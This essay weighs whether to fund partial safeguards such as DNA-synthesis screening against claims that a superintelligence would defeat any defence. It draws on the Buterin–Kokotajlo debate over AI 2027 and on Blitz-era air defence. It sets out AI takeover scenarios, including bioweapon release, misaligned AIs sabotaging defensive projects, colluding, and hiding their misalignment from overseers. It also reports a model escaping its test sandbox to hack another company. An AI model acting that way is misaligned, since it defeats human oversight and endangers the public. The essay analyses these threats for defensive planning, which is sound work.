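# Whether partial safeguards are worth having when the worst threat would defeat them

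## The argument for neglecting partial safeguards and the reply to it

Most defences against catastrophe, such as border checks and firewalls, stop some attackers and miss others, and whoever pays for them has to judge how much the misses matter. That judgement is harder when someone claims that the most dangerous attacker would get past any possible defence. The most debated example is a hostile artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than its human opponents.

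A funder might be considering a grant for DNA-synthesis screening. Laboratories can order synthetic DNA online from companies that make it. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) is an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, helped to organise. Under the screening it describes, these companies would check each order for sequences of concern, verify that the customer is legitimate, and keep records so that investigators can trace anything that slips through. An adviser might object that a superintelligence would get round the screening. Even if the adviser is right, it is still unclear what the funder should do.

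A partial safeguard, such as screening, is a measure that stops or weakens some attacks or accidents but would fail against the most capable threat considered. A threat level is a band of threats of similar capability. The levels run from accidents and lone attackers, through states and present AI systems, to superintelligence. Superintelligence here means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence*, also includes general wisdom and social skills. An uncounterable threat is one that no available defence would stop once it exists, though people might still prevent it from arising. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

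Safeguards also act at different stages. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience helps people survive it once it is global. Screening DNA orders is prevention, while a stockpile of protective masks is part of response, or of resilience if the outbreak is already global.

The argument for neglect is that a safeguard deserves little or no effort if it fails against the worst threat. The adviser's objection amounts to this argument when someone treats it as a reason to refuse the grant.

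### The case against hardening the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story about a rogue AI named Sable. A page of its online supplement, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, considers whether extra years would help. It says governments could use the time to require every DNA-synthesis laboratory to verify that it is not making anything known to be dangerous, and to improve internet security so much that an AI would struggle to hide its code online. But it concludes that even a massive effort of this kind "probably wouldn't help much" against a hostile AI smarter than humans.

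Part of the argument is that the defences are poor. If US regulators restricted American suppliers, a laboratory abroad might still fill a suspicious order for a high enough price. A blacklist of known viruses would miss new ones, and a clever AI might fool a more intelligent check. Foreign spies can listen to US officials' calls through holes in the telephone network that regulators have struggled to close. Simple AI tools could patch superficial flaws in the internet, but an AI able to overhaul all of it so thoroughly that a superintelligence could find no gap would almost surely be dangerous itself.

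Better rules would answer some of this. The supplement described existing rules on synthesis as being in their infancy in mid-2025, and they are still incomplete: a newer US policy covers federally funded science and leaves everyone else to Congress, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

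The rest of the argument would hold even if the rules were perfect. The page argues that any channel through which a superintelligence can do good is also one through which it can do harm. If it were shut out of the DNA laboratories, it could found a religion, buy robots to build a secret laboratory, or (most likely, on this view) use some channel that nobody has thought of. This is an extreme case of substitution, in which an attacker switches from a defended route to an undefended one. On this account, a superintelligence always has a second plan, whereas a human terrorist who cannot buy DNA may not. The page concludes that the time to stop a rogue superintelligence is "before it gets created".

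This argument is about smarter-than-human AI. The supplement calls present efforts "fully ineffective for this purpose", meaning for stopping a superintelligence. It does not claim that screening is worthless against a human attacker, and a reader can accept the whole passage and still want to hinder a small group trying to build a pathogen.

*Maybe use bioLMs to mitigate pre-ASI biorisk*, a forum post from about 2025, proposes that synthesis companies screen orders with AI models trained on biological sequences. It concedes that this would "obviously not" help anyone survive superintelligence, but still calls it "kind of insane and undignified" not to build the best filters available.

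### What the argument for neglect has to assume

Getting from "a superintelligence would defeat it" to "don't fund it" takes more than the adviser said. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Screening would fail against a superintelligence.
2. Nearly all of the risk comes from superintelligence.
3. Screening does not affect whether a hostile superintelligence arises, or when.
4. The same money and effort would do more good elsewhere.
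5. So screening deserves little or no money or effort.

The adviser supplied only the first line, which is not enough to decide the funding question. Smoke alarms are no use in an earthquake, but people in earthquake country still buy them because houses there also catch fire.

Whether nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence depends partly on which harms the funder counts. If the funder counts only existential catastrophes, biological attacks by humans may be a small share of the total. That share is larger if the funder also counts a pandemic that kills ten million people but leaves civilisation standing, even if their beliefs about AI are the same.

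In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ajeya puts the risk from AI at roughly 20–30% and the risk from biology at roughly 1–3%, counting only existential risk. These are personal estimates, and she says she largely takes the biological figure from a colleague. She guesses that this figure includes people using AI tools to make worse pathogens, but leaves out a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human interests) using bioweapons to seize power. Since biological defences might also help in that last case, she thinks the comparison somewhat understates their importance.

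Those numbers support the premise about the share of risk fairly well, since AI accounts for roughly nine tenths of the two risks together. Yet Ajeya suggests that a number of generalists should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. She argues that biology is more neglected and has more straightforward work to do, such as pathogen detection and stockpiling protective equipment. (She does not mention screening, and her advice concerns careers, not grants.) She is comparing marginal value, the difference that one more unit of money or effort makes to the outcome. At the middle of her ranges, 25% for AI and 2% for biology, a grant that removed a hundredth of the biological risk would do as much for survival as one that removed about a thousandth of the AI risk. Which of those reductions is easier to achieve with a grant depends on the projects available, not on the sizes of the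 two risks.

The argument for neglect is weakest in its claim that the money would do more good elsewhere. If true, that claim is sufficient reason to refuse the grant, and the three earlier premises serve only as evidence for it. That evidence is not very strong. A threat can account for most of the danger even if a funder can do little about it, and the harder it is to counter, the fewer defences there are to fund. The remaining option is to prevent the threat from arising, so a supporter of neglect needs some reason to think extra money would help with that.

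The argument also assumes that screening does not affect the arrival of superintelligence, which could be wrong in either direction. A safeguard might delay the day when an AI system can do irreparable harm, which would be a reason to have it. It might also persuade people that the problem is under control. *Maybe use bioLMs to mitigate pre-ASI biorisk* concedes that its proposed filters could make things worse on net if their main effect were more complacency about superintelligence. Anyone who makes that objection is no longer claiming that screening makes no difference to superintelligence, and needs some evidence about how funders and governments react.

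### The wetlab exchange and the case for partial safeguards

Both sides appear in *Why not constrain wetlabs instead of AI?*, a question with six answers posted on the forum LessWrong in about 2023. The questioner asked why governments shouldn't regulate laboratories instead, since most stories about AI killing everyone involve engineered pathogens or nanotechnology. Governments already regulate chemistry, the questioner argued, but have little experience regulating software. A law against paying a stranger online to print any DNA you like also sounds reasonable, while requiring permission to run a program on your own computer would be an extraordinary change.

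One person answered that something much smarter than a human has many ways to take control, and that closing only one gives a "false sense of security". They quoted a scenario that involves no biology: the AI hacks most of the world's computers, acquires money, hires or blackmails people, and has them build its robots. Someone else in the thread called this "a fully general argument" and recommended the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer of defence has holes and an attack succeeds only where the holes line up.

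The reply has a point, since the same objection would dismiss any single safeguard against a clever adversary. But layering safeguards works well only when they fail for different reasons. An attacker who can find the hole in every layer would cause a shared failure, in which several safeguards fail together from one cause. The Swiss cheese model is therefore a strong argument for layering safeguards against terrorists, but a much weaker one for layering them against a superintelligence.

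Another objection to the proposal was that governments have enforced drug laws worldwide for about a century, yet drugs are still sold nearly everywhere at reasonable prices. A credible biology laboratory also needs less infrastructure than training a large AI model, and is less conspicuous. If this is right, controls on laboratories would do poorly against ordinary criminals too, so the objection doesn't depend on any claim about superintelligence. I would not give the comparison with drug laws too much weight.

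The drug trade serves millions of repeat customers, while very few people want to order a dangerous virus, so modest obstacles might stop a larger share of them than of drug buyers. But one successful order could be enough to cause a disaster.

The most useful reply was that defences help when they protect the world's weakest link, the weakness that the least capable AI could exploit, even though a true superintelligence has many routes to power. Strengthening that link raises the level of ability an AI needs to take over, which gives researchers more time to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) when they need it most. Laboratory controls were considered unpromising in the same reply, because nanotechnology demands very high intelligence and an AI that had mastered it could get around any restriction on ordering DNA.

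That verdict holds for nanotechnology, but an engineered pandemic is a cruder plan. In another answer to *Why not constrain wetlabs instead of AI?*, Jackson Wagner wrote that better protective equipment would be useless against advanced nanotechnology but might foil an attack that relied on a pathogen. He expected almost all biosecurity work aimed at the worst cases to help whether the attacker was a human or an AI, though he agreed that such patches "would be worth little in the face of a truly superintelligent AI".

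Someone arguing for the grant can accept the adviser's point entirely. People can misuse synthetic DNA now, before any superintelligence exists, and screening that stops some of them reduces a present danger. AI systems will probably not go from harmless to unstoppable in one step, and an intermediate system, or a person using one, may depend on the crude route that screening blocks. Delay is also valuable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* that screening can buy time while other biological defences catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argues more broadly for making the world less vulnerable in the post that *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* discusses.

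None of this requires agreement about AI, as FAI's letter states explicitly. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*. Their signatures show that people with very different expectations of AI can want the same safeguard, though they are not evidence that screening works.

The claim about time is the weakest part of the reply. Extra time matters "only if humanity uses it to change its course", as the If Anyone Builds It supplement puts it. A year's delay may be worth very little against superintelligence if researchers and governments carry on as usual, though it still protects people from human attackers for that year.

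### Why naming a fallacy does not settle the matter

Supporters of partial safeguards can say that the adviser commits what economists now call the nirvana fallacy. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the nirvana approach, which compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one when the real choice is between arrangements that could exist. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), he was responding to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private enterprise would invest too little in invention and concluded that government or some other non-profit body should finance it. Demsetz replied that examining private enterprise alone could not show whether government would do better.

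An adviser who rejects screening because it is imperfect makes this mistake, but one who rejects it because the money would achieve more in a campaign to prevent superintelligence is comparing real options. Demsetz's test then applies to the campaign too, so the adviser has to estimate its chances of success and how much the grant would improve them. The test doesn't favour closing every gap in a defence either, because some gaps would cost too much to close. Demsetz noted that mining companies likewise leave some iron ore in the ground because it costs too much to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that.

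The economist Albert Hirschman gave this argument a second label, the futility thesis. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988) describes it as the claim that an attempted change is only cosmetic and leaves the deep structures of society untouched. His 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, as quoted in the blog post *Reactionary rhetoric*, describes the charge that reforms "simply fail to 'make a dent.'" Hirschman also discussed the perversity thesis, that a reform worsens the problem it was meant to cure, and remarked that the two are hard to maintain together. Critics of screening face that difficulty if they argue both that it changes nothing and that it creates dangerous complacency.

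But Hirschman was cataloguing forms of argument, and a familiar form can carry a true conclusion. Hirschman himself noted that reactionaries have no monopoly on these arguments, and that their opponents use them whenever they are plausible. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books calls the standard objections "often wrong", which leaves room for the occasions when they are right. Some safeguards really are futile. To find out whether screening is one of them, the funder has to work through these questions, in this order:

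1. Is it true that no defence would work against the worst threat, and how reliable have similar claims been in the past?
2. How much of the risk comes from weaker threats, including those that arrive before the worst one?
3. How far would the safeguard reduce that risk, how much time would it buy, and would anyone use the time?
4. Could substitution, shared failure or complacency make the safeguard useless or harmful?
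5. Does the next unit of money do more good here than in the best alternative, including work to keep the worst threat from arising?

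## Testing the claim that no defence would work

The adviser said that screening would fail against a superintelligence. People often stretch this into the claim that no defence would work, which is much harder to establish. Screening guards one route to one kind of weapon, and it is easy to think of ways round it. To show that no defence would work, the adviser has to rule out every combination of defences, including some that nobody has built yet.

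### What "it cannot be countered" could mean

The larger claim is too vague to test until someone specifies an adversary, a date, a budget and a measure of success. One testable version is that no set of defences governments could deploy by 2030, for 1% of world output a year, would give humans even a one-in-ten chance of keeping control if an AI far better than every person and every other AI system attacked them. That version could well be true, but changing any of the four details can change the answer.

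Whether a defence would work probably depends most on the adversary. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) distinguishes an AI that infiltrates important systems after its release and strikes when it is ready from one that attempts a "blitz" before release, using weaknesses that already exist. Repairing known weaknesses is a sensible defence against a blitz but a poor one against patient infiltration. In a comment on the post, otto.barten observed that people picture very different peak levels of AI ability and kinds of attack, and that they might agree on whether attack or defence wins if they fixed the scenario first. otto.barten concluded that there is no consensus for now and that people should take both outcomes into account.

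Dates and prices are easier to determine. With ten more years, builders could fit air filters in a great many buildings, if someone paid for them. A defence that nobody will pay for protects people no better than one that is physically impossible, but a funder can sometimes provide the money.

"Countered" could mean several things in this claim. Suppose an AI releases an engineered disease that kills 99% of people and leaves about 80 million alive. That is an appalling failure of total defence. The defences still worked if the standard is the survival of some people, although survival is worth much less if the survivors cannot rebuild or the AI goes on hunting them. A third standard is deterrence, which defences meet if they leave the AI so unsure of the outcome that it never attacks. Defences that would perform badly in a war might still meet this standard. Proving that total defence is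 impossible therefore does not show that survival or deterrence is impossible too.

### Why a superintelligence might defeat everything

The most detailed argument on this subject took place in July 2025 and concerned *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In the scenario, superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In the worse ending, an AI named Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, lets them spread unnoticed until they have infected almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

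In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argued that this would be far harder than the story suggests. Kokotajlo reposted the essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and the comments there contain the three main reasons people give for thinking defence is hopeless.

One objection is that the AI would find another route. A commenter named Viliam imagined it using several at once: a virus released everywhere on the same day, poison in the drinking water, household appliances turned against their owners, and drones for anyone left. This objection has less force against defences that cover many routes than against a single safeguard such as screening, since an air filter can catch a pathogen without anyone having identified it or its maker. Still, if one undefended route is enough for a takeover, defending all the others won't prevent it.

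The AI might also use methods that nobody has foreseen. Abram Demski wrote that a misaligned superintelligence's actual method would probably be better than any specific plan people could come up with. Another commenter, Cody Albert, said the bioweapon in *AI 2027* was just an easy method to picture, and that asking for the likely method means asking people to think like a superintelligence. Describing a particular attack doesn't support this argument, and rebutting one doesn't weaken it, because the argument rests on beliefs about how far the AI's abilities would exceed everyone else's and how many devastating methods remain undiscovered. Gavin Runeblade suspected that arguments about mechanisms are usually a proxy for disagreement about those beliefs.

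Sabotage is the most specific of the three reasons, and probably the hardest to answer. Demski pointed out that in *AI 2027* all the new defensive technology would come from AI systems, and the best of those systems belong to one coalition. If a defence would hinder a takeover, the coalition could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo expected such a coalition to fund many impressive defensive projects but leave out the ones that would stop it.

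This worry applies much less to defences that people can make without advanced AI, such as a stockpile of protective masks. A hostile superintelligence might still interfere with the computers used to distribute the masks.

### Buterin's biological defences

Buterin accepts most of the scenario for the sake of argument. But he objects that Consensus-1 gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029 in the same scenario.

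He starts with airborne disease. Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by R0, the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If countermeasures push the effective figure below 1, the outbreak shrinks. Buterin suggests three kinds of countermeasure, with a rough guess for each:

- Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light clean the air and cut transmission fourfold.
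- Constant passive testing tells people within hours that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, which cuts it threefold.
- Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways cuts it by a factor of 1.5.

Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut (4 × 3 × 1.5), within the 10- to 20-fold range that he states. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. The usual estimate of R0 for measles is 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut brings it down to between 0.7 and 1. A tenfold cut leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would still spread, so his claim holds only at the upper end of his range.

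It also requires almost everyone to have all three countermeasures. Suppose each one reaches only half of the occasions on which people might infect each other, independently of the others. Cleaner air then cuts transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and the other two cut it by factors of 1.5 and 1.2. Together they cut transmission about 3-fold instead of 18-fold, and someone with measles would still infect four to six people. That would slow an outbreak and save lives, but it would not stop the outbreak. An AI could presumably also design something worse than measles.

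The threefold cut from testing depends on noticing the disease, which the weapons in *AI 2027* are meant to prevent. The PCR tests familiar from Covid can find only genetic sequences that someone already knows. Buterin relies instead on machines that read unfamiliar sequences from the environment in real time. He thinks that with enough of them in use, it would be very hard for a weapon to reach the whole world unnoticed, even if the attacker used several agents that were dangerous only in combination. If detection failed, cleaner air and stronger immunity would still give a sixfold cut.

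Buterin argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. He also describes wearable devices that print and inject treatments as needed. He admits that these are science fiction, though no more so than the scenario he is answering.

He also admits that the biological argument does not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things). He says neither could produce the sudden, clean victory in the story and that it is easier to see how to defend against them, but he gives little argument for this. He accepts that a full-scale biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did.

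### His preconditions: local control, secure computers and independent minds

None of these measures would help if the AI already controlled the people and machines operating them, so Buterin states three preconditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. It must also not control information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defence.

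Buterin thinks the outcome of the first depends on whether governments all rely on one supplier or build some of their own systems. He spends more time on hacking, which many people consider hopeless to defend against. He agrees that in the short term, an attacker with exclusive access to a superintelligent bug-finder would find plenty of bugs. But developers with similar tools could find them before releasing the software. Some flaws would remain because human intentions are hard to specify, and companies would tolerate others in unimportant programs. He does not think either reason applies to the systems that keep people alive.

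He supports this with a survey that he had an AI tool compile, which shows bugs per thousand lines of code declining. This is weak evidence. He also argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies, thinking 2,400 times as fast as humans, cannot write secure code, then superintelligence is much less powerful than *AI 2027* supposes. That is a fair point about whether secure code could exist, but it helps the defenders only if some of those copies work for them.

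There is now better evidence that AI can help with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI systems also had to write the verified code, they succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, but only 44% in Rust, a widely used programming language, and 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs.

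Buterin returned to the subject in May 2026. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) presents his view as contrarian, because most discussion had been about how AI makes weaknesses easier to find. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he now proposes proving the essential core of a system secure and isolating the rest in sandboxes. This is more modest and more believable than trying to make all code flawless. But a proof covers only what the specification mentions, and sandboxes can fail, as one did in July 2026, when an OpenAI model used previously unknown flaws to break out of its test sandbox and hack another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo discusses the incident in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

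The number of attempts matters too. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes defence as winning most of the time while attackers get many more attempts than they used to. If a system has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will still get through at least once about 63% of the time.

Buterin wants to counter persuasion with a less centralised flow of information and a personal AI, running on the user's own device, that warns of manipulation. He cites a Taiwanese app that checks messages on people's phones. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from a slightly less capable AI. He doubts that everyone could have this help in time, but says it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

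### Deterrence through partial failure

Buterin argues that a high probability of "an attack even partially failing" would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't expect these defences to win a war outright.

He gives no figures, but a little algebra shows what this depends on. Let W be the value to the AI of complete control, S the value of carrying on as it is, and F the value of an attack that partly fails. If p is the chance of complete success, attacking is better than waiting when

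pW + (1 − p)F > S, or equivalently p > (S − F)/(W − F).

Suppose complete control is worth 100 to the AI, its present position is worth 80, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. It should then attack only if it is more than 80% sure of complete success, and fairly modest defences might create enough doubt. If its present position is worth only 20, perhaps because it expects its makers to replace it soon, it should attack if its chance of success is above 20%. If a partly failed attack would still leave it with 90, it should attack whatever its chance of complete success, because either outcome is better than its present position.

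In effect, Kokotajlo argues in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that the last case is the realistic one. He agrees that Buterin's defences, if they met the preconditions, could prevent an instant decapitation, but not that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the combined industries of the United States and China. Viliam argued more bluntly that the AI could ignore people who survived underground, because they could not build a rival economy without revealing themselves.

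Lukas Finnveden answered that Buterin's condition about local control was meant to address this, because there might be no single army for Consensus-1 to command. He doubted that police forces could match a national military, but thought a government might buy AI for different military units from different companies. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could do this. He expected it not to, because doing so would slow the country down against China, its leaders would already have decided that their AI was safe, and the AI would be very good at lobbying.

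So a partial defence can deter the AI only if survivors can leave it worse off after a failed attack than it was before. Kokotajlo granted that real events would probably be messier than his story, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly to save words.

### What the dispute turns on

Much of the disagreement is about whether the defenders would have a trustworthy AI nearly as strong as the attacker's. Buterin assumes they would: his second-strongest AI installs the filters, and his slightly weaker analyst resists the persuader. Kokotajlo replied that no such system exists in the *AI 2027* ending. OpenBrain, the leading US company in the story, wrongly believes that it has solved alignment, and its Chinese rival has raced just as hard and also has a misaligned AI. US leaders would not trust an analyst built by the rival, he said, "nor should they".

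Eli Lifland thought people's ability in 2028 to tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one mattered more than their ability to build an aligned one. A misaligned AI would then have to keep them from discovering how to tell the two apart, which might be a real constraint on a system only somewhat smarter than humans.

Having several AI systems does not guarantee a defence, because they might all be misaligned and agree to divide the spoils. Tom Davidson asked why they would bargain only with each other. A single faction could inform on the rest, and humans could offer it a deal backed by courts and laws that they intended to keep. Thane Ruthenis replied that humans could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would rig any tool it gave them for checking its good faith. Finnveden favoured offering deals anyway but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He put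 the chance that humans would make a generous offer below 50%, even if such an offer would work. Davidson noted that a small payment from a few people might be enough for an AI with limited appetites. These arguments make collusion less certain, but defenders still could not rely on any of the AIs to help them.

Davidson's more practical answer to sabotage was for OpenBrain's staff to ask their AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up a separate list. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the humans had found, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train against it. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant. He said that outsiders cannot get OpenAI to adopt the governance reforms they favour, yet nobody treats its inaction as proof of bad intent. Finnveden pointed out that a company has far more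 power over its own AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo, who had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI, conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted it. Davidson thought the company was unlikely to make this much effort.

The size of the leader's advantage also matters. Kokotajlo accepted that a friendly AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack quickly enough. But he expected companies to merge or fail, and thought a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would have been more hopeful with several companies within three months of each other, but he expected making an AI safe to take longer than that. Davidson thought a six-month lag was fine because rolling out physical infrastructure takes years.

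Both views could be right about different attacks. If a takeover needs three years of factory building, a defender who is six months behind still has time to respond, but that delay could decide the outcome if the attacker needs only stolen passwords and one laboratory. Slow construction also delays defenders, who have buildings to refit, which favours defences installed before the attack begins.

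People might not install these defences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid had not led governments to shut down gain-of-function research (work that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them), let alone invest heavily in fast defences. This is a serious reason to expect the world to be unprepared, but it does not show that preparation would fail. A funder is one of the few people who could prove the expectation of unpreparedness wrong.

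### What both sides said in 2026

Kokotajlo had challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, predicting that he would struggle to explain who built the defences and when. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their own hopeful scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It recommends, rather than predicts, a plan in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

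In his interview with 80,000 Hours later that month, Kokotajlo said he was mostly not worried about terrorists and criminals using AI, because defenders with more money and better AI could probably beat them. Biological weapons were a possible exception, since one effective pathogen might be very hard or impossible to deal with. He proposed investing heavily in hardening the world against attack, training AI models to refuse dangerous requests, and keeping the models' weights (the files needed to run and modify them) out of terrorists' hands. For superintelligence, he relied instead on delay and on solving alignment.

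Kokotajlo's plan would also change some of the facts the 2025 dispute depended on. It would make companies publish their research so that others could catch up, which would leave no one with a large lead, and it would give everyone more years to prepare. Buterin had also wanted to slow superintelligence and spread AI ability more widely, so their views are closer than their exchange suggests. However, Kokotajlo's team put the chance of anything like the plan happening at only 5–20%, and he cited roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it did.

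AI companies have started to make the case for defence too. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. But a defence that depends on the most advanced AI may hasten the danger it is meant to counter, a problem that DNA screening and air filters don't have.

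### Telling a supported claim from an assumed one

When someone says that no defence would work, the funder can begin by asking against which adversary, by what date, at what price, and whether "work" means total protection, survival or deterrence. If the answer is just "a superintelligence", the funder cannot yet assess the claim.

The funder can then check whether both sides benefit from the same progress. An adviser who gives the attacker five years of AI-driven invention and leaves the defenders with today's equipment has assumed the conclusion, unless something stops the inventions from spreading. Sabotage or a large lead would do that, and the funder can ask what evidence there is for either.

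It also helps to ask what would change the adviser's mind. Kokotajlo said his would change if several companies were close together at the frontier and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. People can look for those conditions and even try to bring them about. An adviser who says the AI would always think of something is guessing about the gap in ability. The guess may be correct, but describing imaginary attacks in more detail adds no support for it.

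The claim that no defence would work has real support when the leading AI is hostile, its makers trust it, and no trustworthy rival is close behind. An adviser who thinks there is a 60% chance that a hostile superintelligence would arrive in those conditions still has to say which defences might help in the remaining 40% of cases.

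## How earlier claims of no defence turned out

In the 1930s people claimed that there was no defence against bombers, and many have said much the same about nuclear missiles since the 1950s. The Second World War soon tested the claim about bombers. The evidence about missiles is mostly calculation, because no war has tested that claim, and some of the calculations were badly wrong.

### Bombing before and during the Blitz

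In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and a senior member of Britain's coalition government, told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombs. "The bomber will always get through," he said. The only defence, he said, was offence, which meant killing more women and children more quickly than the enemy did.

In 1937 British planners expected Germany to drop about 600 tons of bombs a day for 60 days. They assumed that each ton would kill or injure 50 people, for a total of about 1.8 million casualties, and expected a third of those people to die. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole of the Second World War, roughly 43,000 of them in the Blitz, the bombing campaign of September 1940 to May 1941.

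The planners overestimated how many people each ton of bombs would kill. They expected about 17 deaths per ton, and the real figure was about one. They did not overestimate the total weight of bombs, since the attack they imagined came to 36,000 tons, around half of what Germany dropped or fired at Britain over the whole war. They could have known better, because German raids in the First World War had caused only about 16 casualties per ton, counting the injured as well as the dead, but they gave most weight to the worst raids.

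Defences explain some of the remaining difference, though nobody knows exactly how much. In February 1935, little more than two years after Baldwin's speech, Robert Watson-Watt showed that an aircraft reflected enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to detect it. By 1940 a chain of radar stations covered the coast, and controllers could send fighters to meet a raid instead of keeping them in the air on patrol. Between July and October 1940 the Luftwaffe lost about 1,700 aircraft, while the Royal Air Force (RAF) lost about 900. The Luftwaffe switched to bombing mostly at night.

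At night the fighters were almost blind. For most of the Blitz the defenders shot down only one or two of every hundred bombers, so Baldwin's sentence remained true. But he was wrong to conclude that only offence could help. Bombers were less accurate in the dark, and people on the ground had some protection. The government handed out steel shelters to half-bury in gardens, and in September 1939 it moved about 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, out of the cities. But many evacuees went home within months, and a count in November 1940 found that only about four in ten Londoners used any kind of shelter at night.

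The defenders also had some luck. The Blitz ended largely because Hitler wanted his bombers for the invasion of the Soviet Union. When much stronger air forces attacked Germany and Japan later in the war, they killed hundreds of thousands of people in each country, which is closer to what the British planners had feared.

Baldwin's reasoning had also affected spending. The RAF gave priority to bombers until December 1937, when Thomas Inskip, the minister responsible for coordinating defence, pressed for more fighters. He argued that Britain only needed to avoid a quick defeat, not inflict one on Germany, and fighters were cheaper than bombers. If ministers had accepted that nothing could stop a bomber, Britain would have had fewer fighters in 1940.

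### How a loss rate of a few per cent adds up

Suppose an air force has 1,000 bombers and no replacements, and the defenders shoot down 5% of them on each raid before they reach the target. The losses add up, even though the defence seems to fail on the first raid, when 950 get through. Only about 490 bombers are left after 14 raids, and about 215 after 30. If q is the share lost on each raid, the average bomber reaches its target (1 − q)/q times before the defenders shoot it down. At a 5% loss rate the whole force delivers 19,000 bomb loads, or 19 per bomber, compared with 9,000, or 9 per bomber, at 10%.

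Doubling the loss rate from 5 to 10 percent per raid cuts the damage from a long campaign by more than half, but it reduces the number of bombers that arrive on the first raid only from 950 to 900 out of 1,000.

These losses accumulate quickly for bomber crews. A tour in RAF Bomber Command was usually 30 operations, and with a 4% chance of loss on each, only 29% of crews would finish. About 44% of Bomber Command's aircrew died in the war. The campaign continued because Britain and its allies trained crews and built aircraft faster than Germany could destroy them. The Americans did pause after heavier losses. On 14 October 1943 they lost 60 of the 291 bombers they sent to Schweinfurt, and they stopped sending bombers deep into Germany without fighter escort until the following year. So attrition ends a campaign only if the attacker can't replace its losses fast enough or its commanders won't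 accept them.

None of this helps much against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, more than 300 American bombers set out for Tokyo, and 14 of them, between 4% and 5%, were lost. The fires killed at least 80,000 people, more than German bombing killed in Britain in the entire war. Five months later, one aircraft destroyed much of Hiroshima with a single bomb.

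### Kahn's argument about the number of dead

By the mid-1950s, thermonuclear weapons had raised official estimates of deaths in a nuclear war to scores of millions, according to the National Security Archive. Many people concluded that preparing for such a war was pointless. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, thought they were treating very different disasters as if they were the same. A table in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* lists outcomes ranging from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a hundred years of recovery.

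Civil defence was supposed to move the country up that table. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) considered shelters, long-term fallout and economic recovery. Its premise was that non-military defence measures, if they could be made to work, might lessen the catastrophe and give the United States a reasonable chance of surviving as a nation. Kahn's *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* (1958) proposed that the government begin with a programme costing about $500 million.

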